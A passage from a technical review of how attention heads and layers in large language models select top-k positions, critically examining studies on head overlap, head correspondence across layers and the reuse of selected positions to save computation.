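None of these three maps compares heads, but a map of layers puts some limits on what the heads can be doing. A layer's averaged attention pattern is the mean of its heads' patterns, so the share of the layer's attention that falls on a set of positions is the mean of its heads' shares. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, the average head gives 93.2% of its weight to the positions in the previous layer's set. At most 4 of the 32 heads in a typical layer could give less than half of their weight to those positions, because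 five such heads would pull the mean below 93.2%.

Most heads in adjacent layers attend to positions from a shared set. They may still divide that set quite differently, since two layers can have the same average attention pattern even if no head in one matches a head in the other.

High coverage can also hide an exception. In a layer of 32 heads, each head accounts for only about 3% of the attention, so coverage in Llama could be 98% even if one head gave more than half of its weight to positions outside the earlier layer's set. This could matter a lot if that head retrieves a name from far back in the text.

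The heatmap in *IndexCache* shows even less about heads. The indexers' selections in adjacent layers overlap by 70% to 100%, so the heads in those layers can attend to mostly the same positions, but the heatmap doesn't show how each head distributes its weight among them.

### Heads in two Qwen models

Li and colleagues recorded top-k sets for individual heads. They wanted to know why Alibaba's Qwen3-Next gained less than the larger Qwen3-235B from letting AI agents work longer on a task. Qwen3-235B uses ordinary attention in every layer. Qwen3-Next is a hybrid that uses ordinary attention only in every fourth layer and a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet in the rest.

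Linear attention replaces the growing list of stored keys and values with a matrix of fixed size, so the cost of each new token doesn't increase with the length of the text. In Gated DeltaNet, a head updates its matrix $S$ at every position and multiplies it by the query to get its output:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

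The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes older content fade. The term in brackets removes part of what the matrix already holds under the current key, and the last term writes the new value there. The number $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the head does both. There are no attention weights in this calculation, but the output is still a weighted sum of the values at earlier positions:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} c_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad c_{t,i} = \beta_i\, k_i^\top \left[\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\left(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top\right)\right] q_t$$

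Li and colleagues used a reconstruction of this kind to find the 128 positions that contribute most to each DeltaNet head. The contributions $c_{t,i}$ differ from attention weights in ways that affect the comparison: they can be negative, need not sum to 1, and tend to shrink with distance because each additional token multiplies them by another $\alpha$.

For each model, the researchers sampled 25 transcripts from each type of task. They first measured how far back the heads attend, weighting the distance to each top-k position by its attention. In most layers of Qwen3-235B, most heads attend to distant context and a few attend to nearby text. The ordinary attention layers of Qwen3-Next are similar, but its DeltaNet layers attend over shorter distances.

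Attention sinks can inflate mean attention distance. A head that gives 0.8 of its weight to the first token of a 100,000-token transcript and the rest to the last few words has a mean distance of about 80,000 tokens, even if it retrieves nothing useful from that far back. Sinks probably don't fully explain the long distances, though, because the ordinary layers of Qwen3-Next have a gate that makes sinks largely unnecessary, and their heads still attend over long distances.

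In Qwen3-235B, overlap between heads of the same layer is relatively high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Li and colleagues suggest that heads converge on the same tokens in the last layers because the model's decision is becoming more certain. The linear attention layers show no clear pattern of this kind, and their heads overlap more on average.

In Qwen3-235B, adjacent layers overlap more than distant ones, and the overlap rises gradually with depth. The ordinary attention layers in Qwen3-Next show the same pattern. Its DeltaNet layers overlap very little with the ordinary layers but a lot with each other, even when far apart.

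These results between layers are hard to interpret without a stated rule for pairing heads. If Li and colleagues paired heads by number, low overlap between two layers might mean only that similar heads have different numbers. If they averaged over all pairs, the result would depend on how similar the heads are within each layer. For example, a layer of 64 heads whose top-k sets share no positions would have an average overlap of only 1/64, or 1.6%, with an exact copy of itself, because each head would match just one head in the copy. With this method, overlap between layers would rise towards the end of the model simply because overlap within layers does.

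Li and colleagues conclude that linear attention makes heads and layers less specialised. But they interpret high overlap inconsistently, as certainty in the last layers of Qwen3-235B and as weak specialisation in the DeltaNet layers, although overlap alone cannot distinguish the two.

A simpler possible explanation for the DeltaNet layers is that contributions shrink with distance. Most heads would then have many of the latest tokens among their top 128 positions, whatever information they extract from them. This would produce high overlap between DeltaNet heads, even in distant layers, and low overlap with ordinary heads that attend further back. Remeasuring overlap without the last few hundred positions would test this.

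The comparison between the two models is weak evidence because they differ in size, training data and number of heads as well as in their attention. Li and colleagues acknowledge the differences in training data and parameters. The comparison between the two kinds of layer inside Qwen3-Next is stronger evidence because both kinds were trained in one model on the same data. It supports the claim that linear attention causes the different pattern of overlap, but not the claim that this pattern reflects weaker specialisation.

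The models' results on agent tasks also don't clearly favour the one with less overlap. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on the agent's context from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-235B improved from 5% to 18% on search tasks, while Qwen3-Next improved only from 22% to 25%. This fits their account of which model benefits more from extra work. But Qwen3-Next was more accurate in search and reasoning at every length they tested. Qwen3-235B was better at coding throughout, and it also scored higher on three standard tests of long texts, with an average of 46.6 compared with 35.8. Which model does better depends on the task, and the models differ in too many other ways to attribute these results to overlap.

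### Do heads in the same layer attend to the same positions?

In *Less Is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that heads largely attend to the same positions, at least when a model reasons at length. They think the tokens that matter for reasoning are important to all heads, and they dispute the common assumption that heads have distinct roles and therefore need separate sets of positions.

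The direct evidence is a set of diagrams. One shows the top 4,000 or so positions for each of the 32 heads in layer 4 of Qwen3-8B, after the model has generated about 20,000 tokens on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most heads share many of these positions. Diagrams for other points in the text and other sets of problems look similar.

The diagrams don't include an overlap figure, and random sets of this size would overlap by about 20%, or about 40% after 10,000 tokens. The overlap is clearest in a band of recent tokens, so some of it reflects a shared bias toward recent text. Yang and colleagues write that the pattern persists across layers, but all of their diagrams show layer 4.

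They also have indirect evidence from a method that gives all heads the same positions. The first two layers attend to the whole text. At a selection layer, each head proposes its top positions, and the method merges the proposals into one ranking. It keeps the highest-ranked positions for three quarters of the available places and fills the remaining quarter with the most recent tokens. All heads in the following layers then use this set. Yang and colleagues compared their method with TidalDecode, in which each head keeps its own set. On AIME problems from 2024, Qwen3-8B achieved the following accuracy:

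| Positions per head | One shared set | Separate sets (TidalDecode) | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 73.8% | 53.3% | 74.5% |
| 4,000 | 75.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| 6,000 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

The shared set almost matches full attention with only 2,000 positions, a small fraction of a typical solution of about 15,000 tokens. The model therefore doesn't need a separate set for each head on these problems. The heads may still attend to different positions within the shared set, since each computes its own weights there.

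The advantage over TidalDecode is also partly due to the places reserved for recent tokens. In a test that appears to use a single AIME problem, Yang and colleagues varied the number of reserved places. With none reserved, the shared set captured more of the model's attention than TidalDecode did, but the model still got the answer wrong. It solved the problem when a quarter, half or three quarters of the places were reserved.

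Another of their experiments suggests a different reason why the shared set does well. They measured how much attention each method captured when every layer made its own selection, and when layer 2 selected once for all later layers. Separate sets were competitive in the first case, as expected, because a head's own top-k set captures at least as much of that head's attention as any other set of the same size. In the second case, they captured much less attention than the shared set.

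If a head in layer 2 and the same-numbered head in a later layer attend to different positions, a separate set taken from the layer 2 head alone will contain the wrong positions for the later head. A shared set contains positions from many heads, so it is more likely to include the right ones. The shared set may therefore succeed more because same-numbered heads don't correspond across layers than because heads within a layer agree.

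Even the shared set becomes outdated in later layers. In Qwen3-8B, Yang and colleagues normally make a second selection at layer 12. With 2,000 positions, omitting this selection reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 73% to 58%, and moving it to layer 5 reduced accuracy to 53%. With 8,000 positions, omitting it reduced accuracy only from 77% to 70%. These results agree with the low overlap between early and late layers in *IndexCache*, and they qualify the claim that the important positions are stable throughout a model.

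The shared set also has limits on other tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek derived from Llama scored 36% with a shared set of 1,000 positions, compared with just over 42% for full attention, and it needed a larger set to match full attention. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could find a single planted fact in a text of 10,000 tokens with a shared set of only 32 positions. A small set is enough for that task because every head that helps with it needs the same few tokens.

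Li and colleagues found contrary evidence, a V-shaped curve in which heads in the middle layers have relatively diverse top-k sets. They averaged attention over whole sentences, so the diversity at individual tokens may be greater. Their curve shows that the middle layers are more diverse than the early and late ones, but they quote no values, so we can't tell how diverse the middle layers are.

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Layer 4 of Qwen3-8B is near the start of the model, and Li and colleagues also find higher overlap between heads in early layers. The studies also use very different values of k. The sets in Yang and colleagues' diagrams contain about a fifth of the text, while 128 positions in an agent's transcript are often less than 0.2% of it. Two heads can have none of their top 128 positions in common and still share most of their top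 4,000.

Deshmukh and colleagues provide some evidence that the size of the sets matters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared one shared set per layer with separate sets for groups of heads, which they matched between layers by similarity. The separate sets gave more consistent accuracy, and their advantage was clearest when the sets were small. We would expect this if the heads of a layer draw on a common pool of positions but concentrate on different parts of it.

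## Whether same-numbered heads in neighbouring layers are counterparts

Comparing head 5 of layer 10 with head 5 of layer 11 assumes that the two heads correspond. Nothing in a standard transformer makes them correspond, because a head's number is just the position of its weights within its own layer.

### Reordering heads changes the heatmap but not the model

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads does not affect the result. If heads 2 and 3 of layer 11 are swapped, with each head's query, key, value and output weights moved together, the layer still adds the same vector to the residual stream. Later layers receive only that sum, so the model gives the same output on every text, apart from tiny rounding differences.

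The heatmap does change. Take two layers with three heads each and the following set overlaps:

| | Layer 11, head 1 | Layer 11, head 2 | Layer 11, head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 1 | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Layer 10, head 2 | 15% | 10% | 80% |
| Layer 10, head 3 | 20% | 70% | 15% |

The same-numbered heads are on the diagonal, and their mean overlap is 38%. Swapping heads 2 and 3 of layer 11 swaps the last two columns, which changes the diagonal to 90%, 80% and 70%, with a mean of 80%. Another order gives a mean of 13%. The average over all six possible orders is 37%, which is also the average of all nine cells and the expected overlap of a random pair.

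Training does not favour any particular order either. Each head in a layer normally starts with random weights from the same distribution, and the training procedure treats all heads in the layer alike. Head 5 of layer 10 is therefore no more likely to resemble head 5 of layer 11 than head 19 of layer 11. On average over many training runs, same-numbered heads should overlap as much as random pairs, though the amount may differ by chance in any one model. This holds unless the design ties heads to their numbers, for example by giving each number its own window size or by making layers share weights.

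Grouped-query attention limits how heads can be reordered. A query head can't move to another group on its own, because it would be paired with the wrong keys and values. But whole groups can change places, and so can the query heads within a group. A layer with 32 independent heads has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, while one with 32 query heads in eight groups of four, as in Llama 3.1 8B, still has about 4.4 × 10¹⁵. Head numbers now show which heads in a layer share a key head, as heads 1 to 4 do, but they don't link group 1 to group 1 of the next layer. A researcher who uses random pairings as a baseline should shuffle whole groups, and heads only within them. Shuffling all heads freely would give the right average but could understate how much it varies by chance.

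*Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the heads of each layer before running the model, putting heads likely to search the whole text first and heads that mostly attend to sinks and recent tokens last, so that the software can store each kind in one block. The sorting alone doesn't change the model's output, as long as the output matrix is reordered to match. But low-numbered heads in neighbouring layers would then tend to be of the same kind, so a heatmap of same-numbered heads would probably show more agreement.

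### Same-numbered heads match no better than random pairs

Mu, Wu and colleagues, in *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models*, tested whether same-numbered heads in neighbouring layers of trained models are counterparts. The final version appeared in May 2026, but they analysed four models from 2023 and 2024: LLaMA2-7B, Gemma-7B, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3-70B. An earlier version, *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models* (2024), used 100 texts each from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The final version adds translation and coreference, the task of finding expressions that refer to the same thing. The texts are short, averaging from about 40 tokens in PIQA to 450 in GSM8K.

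For each text, the researchers recorded how the last input token distributes its attention over the text, then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between layers. They compared adjacent layers in four ways:

| Comparison | Divergence between adjacent layers |
|---|---|
| All heads of each layer averaged first | Below about 0.05 |
| Same-numbered heads | About 0.2 |
| Random pairs of heads | Much the same as same-numbered heads |
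| Each head with the most similar head in the preceding layer | Below 0.1 in most layers |

The result in the first row holds for all four models, except in a few layers. The other three rows come only from LLaMA3-8B on GSM8K, so the head-level evidence is much narrower than the evidence on whole layers. Still, same-numbered and random pairs give similar results, as expected from the reordering argument, and Mu and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

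The gap between the first two rows is less surprising than it looks, because averaging can only remove differences between heads. The divergence between two averaged patterns can never exceed the mean divergence between the individual heads, however those heads are paired one to one.

Even a divergence of 0.2 may make the heads look more similar than they are, because two heads that each put 0.8 of their weight on the same sink can't diverge by more than that, even if they share nothing else. Attention sinks in LLaMA3-8B are about this strong in many layers. On one GSM8K problem, the average head in each layer from layer 2 onwards put between 17% and 80% of its weight on the first token.

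Mu and colleagues repeated the comparison of averaged heads on PIQA without the first token, and the divergence between adjacent layers stayed around 0.05. They write that they applied the softmax again to the remaining weights. If they applied it to the original scores, this is the same as rescaling the weights to sum to 1, and the control is good. If they applied it to the weights themselves, it would flatten them (weights of 0.17 and 0.01 would end up only 17% apart) and make all layers look alike. They did not run this control for individual heads.

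Their appendix also lists the five tokens with the most attention in every layer for that GSM8K problem, so top-k overlap can be counted directly. Adjacent layers share an average of 3.9 of the five positions, or 77%. But of the 120 positions shared across the 31 pairs of layers, 95 are either the first token or one of the last three, which cover the end of the question and the "A:" before the answer. The other 25 are in the rest of the problem. This is just an illustration, since it uses a single text and a small k, but most of the overlap in it has little to do with the content of the problem.

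In LLaMA3-8B, the first two layers and layers 11 to 14 have different patterns from the rest, though layers 11 to 14 resemble each other. In Gemma-7B, only the first four layers differ. The same layers differ across tasks, so this seems to be a property of the model.

The researchers also found that the cosine similarity between adjacent layers is close to 1 for the query-key scores but around 0 for the queries, keys and values themselves. According to the 2024 version, similarity rises suddenly when the model multiplies queries by keys, then falls when it applies the attention weights to the values. The researchers infer that layers share attention patterns but perform different functions.

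Same-numbered heads in neighbouring layers may well not be counterparts, but the low similarity of their queries, keys and values is weak evidence for this. A head's internal coordinates are as arbitrary as its number. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys together leaves its attention scores unchanged, and rotating its values leaves its output unchanged if the output matrix undoes the rotation. Two heads that do exactly the same thing could therefore have a cosine similarity of 0 between their values. The comparison becomes meaningful only after the output matrix has mapped each head's result into the residual stream, whose coordinates all layers share.

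### Reusing attention weights without matching heads

If same-numbered heads were counterparts, a layer could reuse the attention weights of the layer before it. Mu and colleagues tried this in LLaMA3-8B on two adjacent layers at a time, giving each head the weights of the same-numbered head in the layer before. In a second test, they gave all positions equal weight in those layers.

Sharing the weights caused severe losses in early layers, while late layers worked almost normally even with equal weights. To keep 90% of its original performance, the model needed its own attention in the early layers for PIQA, in the first half of its layers for MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and in most layers for GSM8K. The good results in late layers don't show that the heads there correspond, because a layer that doesn't need a particular attention pattern can also work with one from a head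 that isn't its counterpart.

When 17 of the 32 layers reused the previous layer's attention weights at once, the model kept only 47% of its original performance, averaged over 12 tests. Mu and colleagues then built a method called LISA, which adds two small trained parts to each sharing layer. One is a network that recombines the scores of all heads in the previous layer into scores for the current layer's heads. The other computes a correction from much smaller queries and keys. With both parts, the model kept 97% of its original performance.

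They also tested the parts separately, with 21 sharing layers and a shorter training run:

| Version of LLaMA3-8B | MMLU | CoQA (conversational questions) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2 | 67.4 | 51.7 |
| Weights shared by head number | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| With the correction only | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| With recombined heads only | 46.5 | 50.3 | 8.0 |
| With both | 56.8 | 63.0 | 26.8 |

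An MMLU score of 0 is below the 25 expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. Recombining the heads repaired most of this damage, and the correction had no effect without recombination. Training alone does not explain the recovery, because another version that kept the sharing between same-numbered heads reached only 35.2 on MMLU and 0 on CoQA, even though it trained a similar number of new parameters on about four times as much text.

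This is the best evidence that sharing by number gives heads the wrong patterns, but it does not show that each head has one counterpart. The network can reorder the earlier heads, but it can also build a head's scores from a mixture of all 32. Its success shows that the previous layer's heads jointly contain much of the information needed in the next layer, although on GSM8K even this was far from enough.

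Head numbers can acquire a meaning if a model shares weights between layers from the start of training. Mu and colleagues trained small models of 12 layers and 164 million parameters, including one in which 8 layers reused the weights of earlier layers head by head. That model averaged 43.2 on six tests, compared with 43.4 for the ordinary model, and the researchers call the sharing lossless. But both models scored close to chance on several of the tests, such as 52% on a two-choice one, so the tests could have missed a real loss. The design also forces same-numbered heads to agree, so the result doesn't show whether they would in models trained in the usual way.

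### Matched heads and pooled heads in Kascade

Kascade, a system by Deshmukh and colleagues, requires less similarity between heads, because a later layer reuses only the selected positions and computes its own weights over them. Five anchor layers select top-k sets, and each reuse layer takes its sets from the nearest anchor layer before it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the anchor layers are 0, 2, 8, 13 and 14, so layer 14 supplies positions to all 17 layers after it. The method therefore depends on heads matching between distant layers as well as neighbouring ones.

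An anchor layer selects one set of positions for each of its eight key heads, and the four query heads that share a key head use the same set. The researchers compute the mass coverage between each key head of a reuse layer and every key head of its anchor layer, on texts from the question-answering dataset MuSiQue. Each head in the reuse layer gets its positions from the anchor head that covers it best. Several reuse heads may share an anchor head, and some anchor heads may go unused.

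On MuSiQue, the researchers compared this mapping with two alternatives: giving each head the set from the same-numbered anchor head, and pooling the weights of all heads into one set for the whole layer. Matching heads by number did worst. This agrees with Mu and colleagues' result, this time in a newer model and with longer texts, and supports the suspicion that the separate sets tested in *Less Is More* did poorly because they were matched by head number. However, the mapped heads had an advantage, since the mapping also came from MuSiQue.

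The comparison between mapped and pooled heads extends to other texts, with k set to 10% of the available positions:

| Test and model | Full attention | Mapped heads | One pooled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.42 | 47.92 | 41.25 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 73.75 | 70.42 | 65.83 |
| LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.92 | 45.02 | 45.70 |
| LongBench, Qwen3-8B | 46.35 | 44.57 | 45.02 |

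Mapped heads did better in both models on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. This was a held-out test, since the mapping came from a different kind of text. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each model attempted each problem eight times. The gap was 16 of 240 attempts in one model and 11 in the other, and each gap would have a standard error of more than 4 percentage points if the attempts were independent. The advantage is more believable because it appeared in both models, but its size is uncertain.

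On LongBench, a collection of 21 long-text tasks, pooling was slightly better in both models. One likely reason is that these tasks consist mostly of reading. While the model reads a prompt, Kascade uses one set for a block of 128 queries, which would be about 32 consecutive tokens with four query heads each. Each token gets its own sets only when the model is writing. Making a set specific to one head helps less when 32 tokens already share it. The AIME solutions also run to about 15,000 tokens, which leaves more chances for one badly chosen set to lead to a wrong answer.

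The reversal between the two tests suggests that heads differ only partly in the positions they need, and that this difference matters more for some tasks than for others. If every head had a fixed counterpart whose positions it needed, mapping should have done better on both tests. Where many heads need the same tokens, a pooled set contains them anyway, without the risk of mapping a head to the wrong anchor. Deshmukh and colleagues report no AIME or LongBench scores for same-numbered heads. Those scores would show how much of the mapping's success depends on choosing the right pairs.

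### Matching heads by their weights

Kascade's mapping depends on the texts used to make it. *Autonomy-of-Heads* avoids this by comparing the weights themselves. The method multiplies each head's key and query matrices to get its query-key part, $M_h = W_K^\top W_Q$, and compares head $h$ of an anchor layer with head $h'$ of a reuse layer by the cosine similarity of these matrices:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h, h') = \frac{\langle M_h, M_{h'} \rangle}{\lVert M_h \rVert \, \lVert M_{h'} \rVert}$$

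The numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The product of the queries and keys does not depend on a head's internal coordinates, unlike the queries and keys on their own. With grouped-query attention, the method averages the similarity over all pairs of query heads in two groups and then maps whole groups.

It matches only the heads likely to search the whole text, which it also identifies from weights. A head qualifies if a few directions dominate its query-key part, so that a small number of features determine what it attends to. The remaining heads keep the sinks and a recent window and borrow nothing. This restriction is sensible because shared sinks and recent tokens would make them match too easily.

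The paper calls the assumption that same-numbered heads have the same function "unreliable", but it argues from principle and reports no score for such pairs. Weights are also an imperfect guide to attention. The formula leaves out the rotations these models use to represent distance, so it could miss that two heads both attend to the previous token. Two heads with similar weights can also attend to different positions, because the residual stream changes between their layers. An obvious test would be whether this method and Kascade's choose the same pairs.

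In another test, reuse layers borrowed the anchor layer's keys and values along with its positions, and performance collapsed. Even matched heads are therefore not replacements for each other, because they can share positions but not keys and values.

### The same problem across training runs

Researchers who train a model twice face the same matching problem, because head 5 of one copy may not resemble head 5 of the other. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 2 to 12 layers, with 50 copies of most designs, each from different random starting weights. They compared each head with every head in the same layer of another copy, using the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on 100 prompts, and kept the best match.

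In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average best match was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. This dip in the middle layers appeared across designs. It was larger in deeper models and smaller in most models trained with weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large. So even when two layers have the same depth, design and training data, many middle-layer heads lack a close counterpart. Heads in adjacent layers of one model also receive different inputs, so there is less reason to expect them to match.

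The high scores in early layers may be weak evidence that each head has a particular counterpart. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a layer and found that they are most alike in the early and late layers. If all heads in a layer resemble each other, any of them will have a good match in another copy, even without a particular counterpart. The middle layers have the most distinctive heads, so matches there are harder to find and more informative.

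### How much a best match proves

The best match among many candidates will score high partly because there were many to choose from. When Bali and colleagues let each head match any head in any layer of the other copy, the scores rose slightly, which they attribute simply to the larger pool of candidates.

Suppose a head's true overlap with every head in the next layer is 50%, and measuring each overlap on a limited number of texts adds a random error of 5 percentage points. The best of 8 candidates would then score about 57% on average, the best of 32 about 60%, and the best of 1,024 about 66%. On new texts, each of these best matches would average 50%. Mu and colleagues treat their best matches as an upper limit and report no check on new texts, so their value of "below 0.1" is probably somewhat too low.

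Testing on held-out texts removes only the part of the score that comes from measurement error. If the true overlaps varied between candidates, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would overlap by about 71%, even on new texts. The match would be real, but a head can have a similar partner among 32 others even if the two layers divide their work differently. To judge such a match, one needs to compare it with the head's best match in a distant layer, or in its own layer, and to check how far the best candidate is ahead of the second best. If the top two are nearly equal, the choice of counterpart is arbitrary.

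Wu and colleagues compared models with different designs and training objectives, including BERT and GPT-2. These models are unlikely to share a division of labour, yet many heads had a close match in another model, although the complete sets of heads differed much more. They also found that many higher layers contain a head very similar to one in the first layer. They interpret this as redundancy, which could explain why models still work after losing many of their heads.

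Best matching also allows several heads to choose the same partner, as in this example:

| | Layer 11, head 1 | Layer 11, head 2 | Layer 11, head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 1 | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Layer 10, head 2 | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Layer 10, head 3 | 25% | 20% | 30% |

All three heads of layer 11 overlap most with head 1 of layer 10, by 75% on average. If each head must have a different partner, the highest possible mean is 57%, and one of the three pairs overlaps by only 30%. Head 3 of layer 10 has no real counterpart. The mean also depends on direction, falling to 57% when each head of layer 10 is paired with its best match in layer 11.

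The 75% is the right figure for an engineer who needs positions for layer 11, because one anchor head can supply any number of later heads. It is misleading about the division of labour, because three heads can use the same positions as an earlier head and still do different work. Mu et al., Deshmukh et al., Bali et al., Wu et al. and *Autonomy-of-Heads* all allow such many-to-one matches, so none of their results shows that heads in different layers correspond one to one.

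## What happens when a layer must use another layer's positions

If the top-k sets of two layers are interchangeable, a model should work just as well when one layer has to use the other's set. Engineers have tested this on many models, because reusing a set saves the computation needed to select a new one. The results are better evidence of interchangeability than a heatmap, which only shows what layers select when each selects its own set.

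### What the swap changes

In *IndexCache*, a reuse layer has no indexer and takes only a list of positions from the nearest anchor layer before it. It still computes its own queries, keys, values, attention weights over those positions, and output. This changes a layer much less than the weight-sharing test that led to LISA, in which layers reused another layer's attention weights.

Suppose that a head in the reuse layer, if it could attend to everything, would give a share $r$ of its weight to the borrowed positions. Let $\bar v_{\text{in}}$ be the weighted average of the values at those positions and $\bar v_{\text{out}}$ the weighted average everywhere else. With only the borrowed set, the softmax rescales the weights inside it to sum to 1, so the head's weighted sum changes from $r\,\bar v_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,\bar v_{\text{out}}$ to $\bar v_{\text{in}}$. The error is

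$$\bar v_{\text{in}} - \left[r\,\bar v_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,\bar v_{\text{out}}\right] = (1-r)\left(\bar v_{\text{in}} - \bar v_{\text{out}}\right)$$

When a layer must use positions chosen by another layer, the error in its output depends on how much of its attention falls outside those positions and on how different the missed information is from the information it keeps. Mass coverage measures only the first factor, and set overlap measures neither.

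When a head attends heavily to an attention sink, a missed position can matter more than its attention weight suggests. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its weight to a sink whose value is close to zero, 0.13 to other positions in the borrowed set, and 0.07 to a single position outside it. The borrowed set holds 93% of the head's attention, but the sink contributes almost nothing to the output, and the missing position has 35% of the remaining weight.

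### Choosing which layers can share

*IndexCache* tested reuse in the same 47-layer model whose adjacent layers share 70% to 100% of their positions. The researchers used a greedy search to decide which indexers to remove. At each step, they tried removing every remaining indexer in turn, except the one in the first layer, and measured the language-modelling loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. They then permanently removed the indexer whose absence gave the lowest loss. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. For comparison, they also kept indexers at even intervals:

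| Indexers kept | How chosen | Long-text tests | General and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 50.2 | 74.6 |
| 1/2 | Even spacing | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| 1/2 | Search | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| 1/4 | Even spacing | 43.0 | 73.8 |
| 1/4 | Search | 49.9 | 74.9 |
| 1/8 | Even spacing | 35.3 | 70.0 |
| 1/8 | Search | 46.1 | 73.7 |

With the search, the model performed almost as well after three quarters of its indexers were removed. Which indexers remain matters more than how many. A quarter chosen by search did better on long texts than half spaced evenly, and an eighth chosen by search did better than a quarter spaced evenly. The loss curve separates about 20 layers that can easily do without an indexer from a smaller group of critical ones, and the ranking was stable when the researchers changed the calibration texts.

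Most layers in this model can therefore use an earlier layer's positions, but a few can't, even though every layer overlaps strongly with its neighbours. The difference hardly showed in the general tests, possibly because many of their prompts are short and 2,048 positions cover most of a short text.

The drop in score also varies between long-text tests. In GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from Z.ai, keeping a quarter of the indexers at even intervals lowered the average of five long-text tests from 78.4 to 72.7. More than half of that drop came from GraphWalks, a set of questions about a graph written out in the prompt. Its score fell from 92.7 to 74.9, while the score on RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, fell only from 97.7 to 96.2. Using a search to choose which layers kept their indexers brought GraphWalks back to 90.3.

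### Why similarity did not find the right layers

Before the loss-based search, *IndexCache* tried a similarity-based method that needed less compute. For each pair of layers, it computed the later layer's attention output twice, once with its own positions and once with the earlier layer's, and took the cosine similarity of the two outputs. It then found the set of anchor layers that maximized the total similarity.

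This measure compares attention outputs, so it reflects function more directly than set overlap does, but it still failed as a way to choose layers. With half of the indexers kept, the layers chosen by similarity averaged 49.8 on three long-text tests, compared with 50.7 for even spacing. The layers chosen by loss averaged 54.0, the same as the original model.

The paper attributes this to similarity being a local measure. A borrowed set may miss a few tokens that hardly change one layer's output but matter for later steps, and the errors accumulate through the model. Early layers are especially vulnerable because their errors pass through the most layers. The total also gives a small error in a critical layer the same weight as one in a layer that matters little.

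Another difference between the two methods could explain part of the result. The similarity scores came from swapping one layer at a time in an otherwise intact model, whereas the greedy search tested each removal with all previous removals in place. A similarity-based search that recomputed the scores after every removal would show how much this matters.

The evidence on set overlap itself is weaker, because *IndexCache* never chose layers by overlap. It only overlaid the blocks of layers grouped by the greedy search on the overlap heatmap and found that they did not fully coincide with the bright blocks. *IndexCache* concludes that neither measure can identify the best layers to share, which is plausible for overlap but untested. Similarity can be a useful guide when engineers adapt it to the purpose, as in Kascade's choice of anchor layers.

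Overlap is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model depends on a layer's own selection. A layer that differs from its neighbour on 600 positions may work just as well with the neighbour's selection if all 600 have tiny weights and ordinary content, while a layer that differs on only 20 may fail if one of them contains the answer. An overlap heatmap would wrongly suggest that the first layer needs its own selection more.

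### Training one set to serve several layers

The swaps above leave the model's weights unchanged. Engineers can also train the model to share. An ordinary indexer imitates only its own layer's averaged attention pattern, but in the joint objective it learns to imitate the patterns of all the layers it serves. If the indexer of layer $\ell$ serves $n$ layers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_t^{(\ell+j)} \,\|\, q_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

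Here $p_t^{(\ell+j)}$ is the attention pattern of layer $\ell+j$ at query position $t$, $q_t^{(\ell)}$ is the indexer's distribution over positions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q_t^{(\ell)}$ is from $p_t^{(\ell+j)}$. *IndexCache* proves that this loss has the same gradient as one that trains the indexer on the average of the $n$ patterns. The indexer thus learns a compromise, which can give little weight to a position that matters to only one layer. If one of four layers gives a position 4% of its weight and the others ignore it, that position has a weight of only 1% in the average.

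After training, it no longer mattered which layers shared positions. In a version of the 47-layer model trained this way, evenly spaced anchors scored 51.6 on the long-text tests with half of the indexers and 50.6 with a quarter, compared with 51.0 for a model with an indexer in every layer. The pattern from the greedy search scored 50.6 with half of the indexers, so it was no longer better than even spacing.

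When the researchers trained each indexer only on its own layer but still made the model share sets during training, the model scored 49.8, which is 1.2 points below the model with all its indexers. The same swap without any training lowered the score by 2.8 points. Part of the recovery therefore seems to come from the reuse layers adapting to the positions they receive, although differences of about a point may be noise.

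Zan and colleagues found that sharing without joint training was much more harmful. They used LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model in which an earlier layer's positions hold 93% of the next layer's attention on average, and asked it to retrieve one line from a text of 128,000 tokens. They trained versions in which each indexer served two or four layers. For the version without joint training, they took a model with an indexer in every layer and simply made pairs of layers share one:

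| Layers per indexer | Joint training | Retrieval accuracy at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 70% |
| 2 | Yes | 96% |
| 4 | Yes | 82% |

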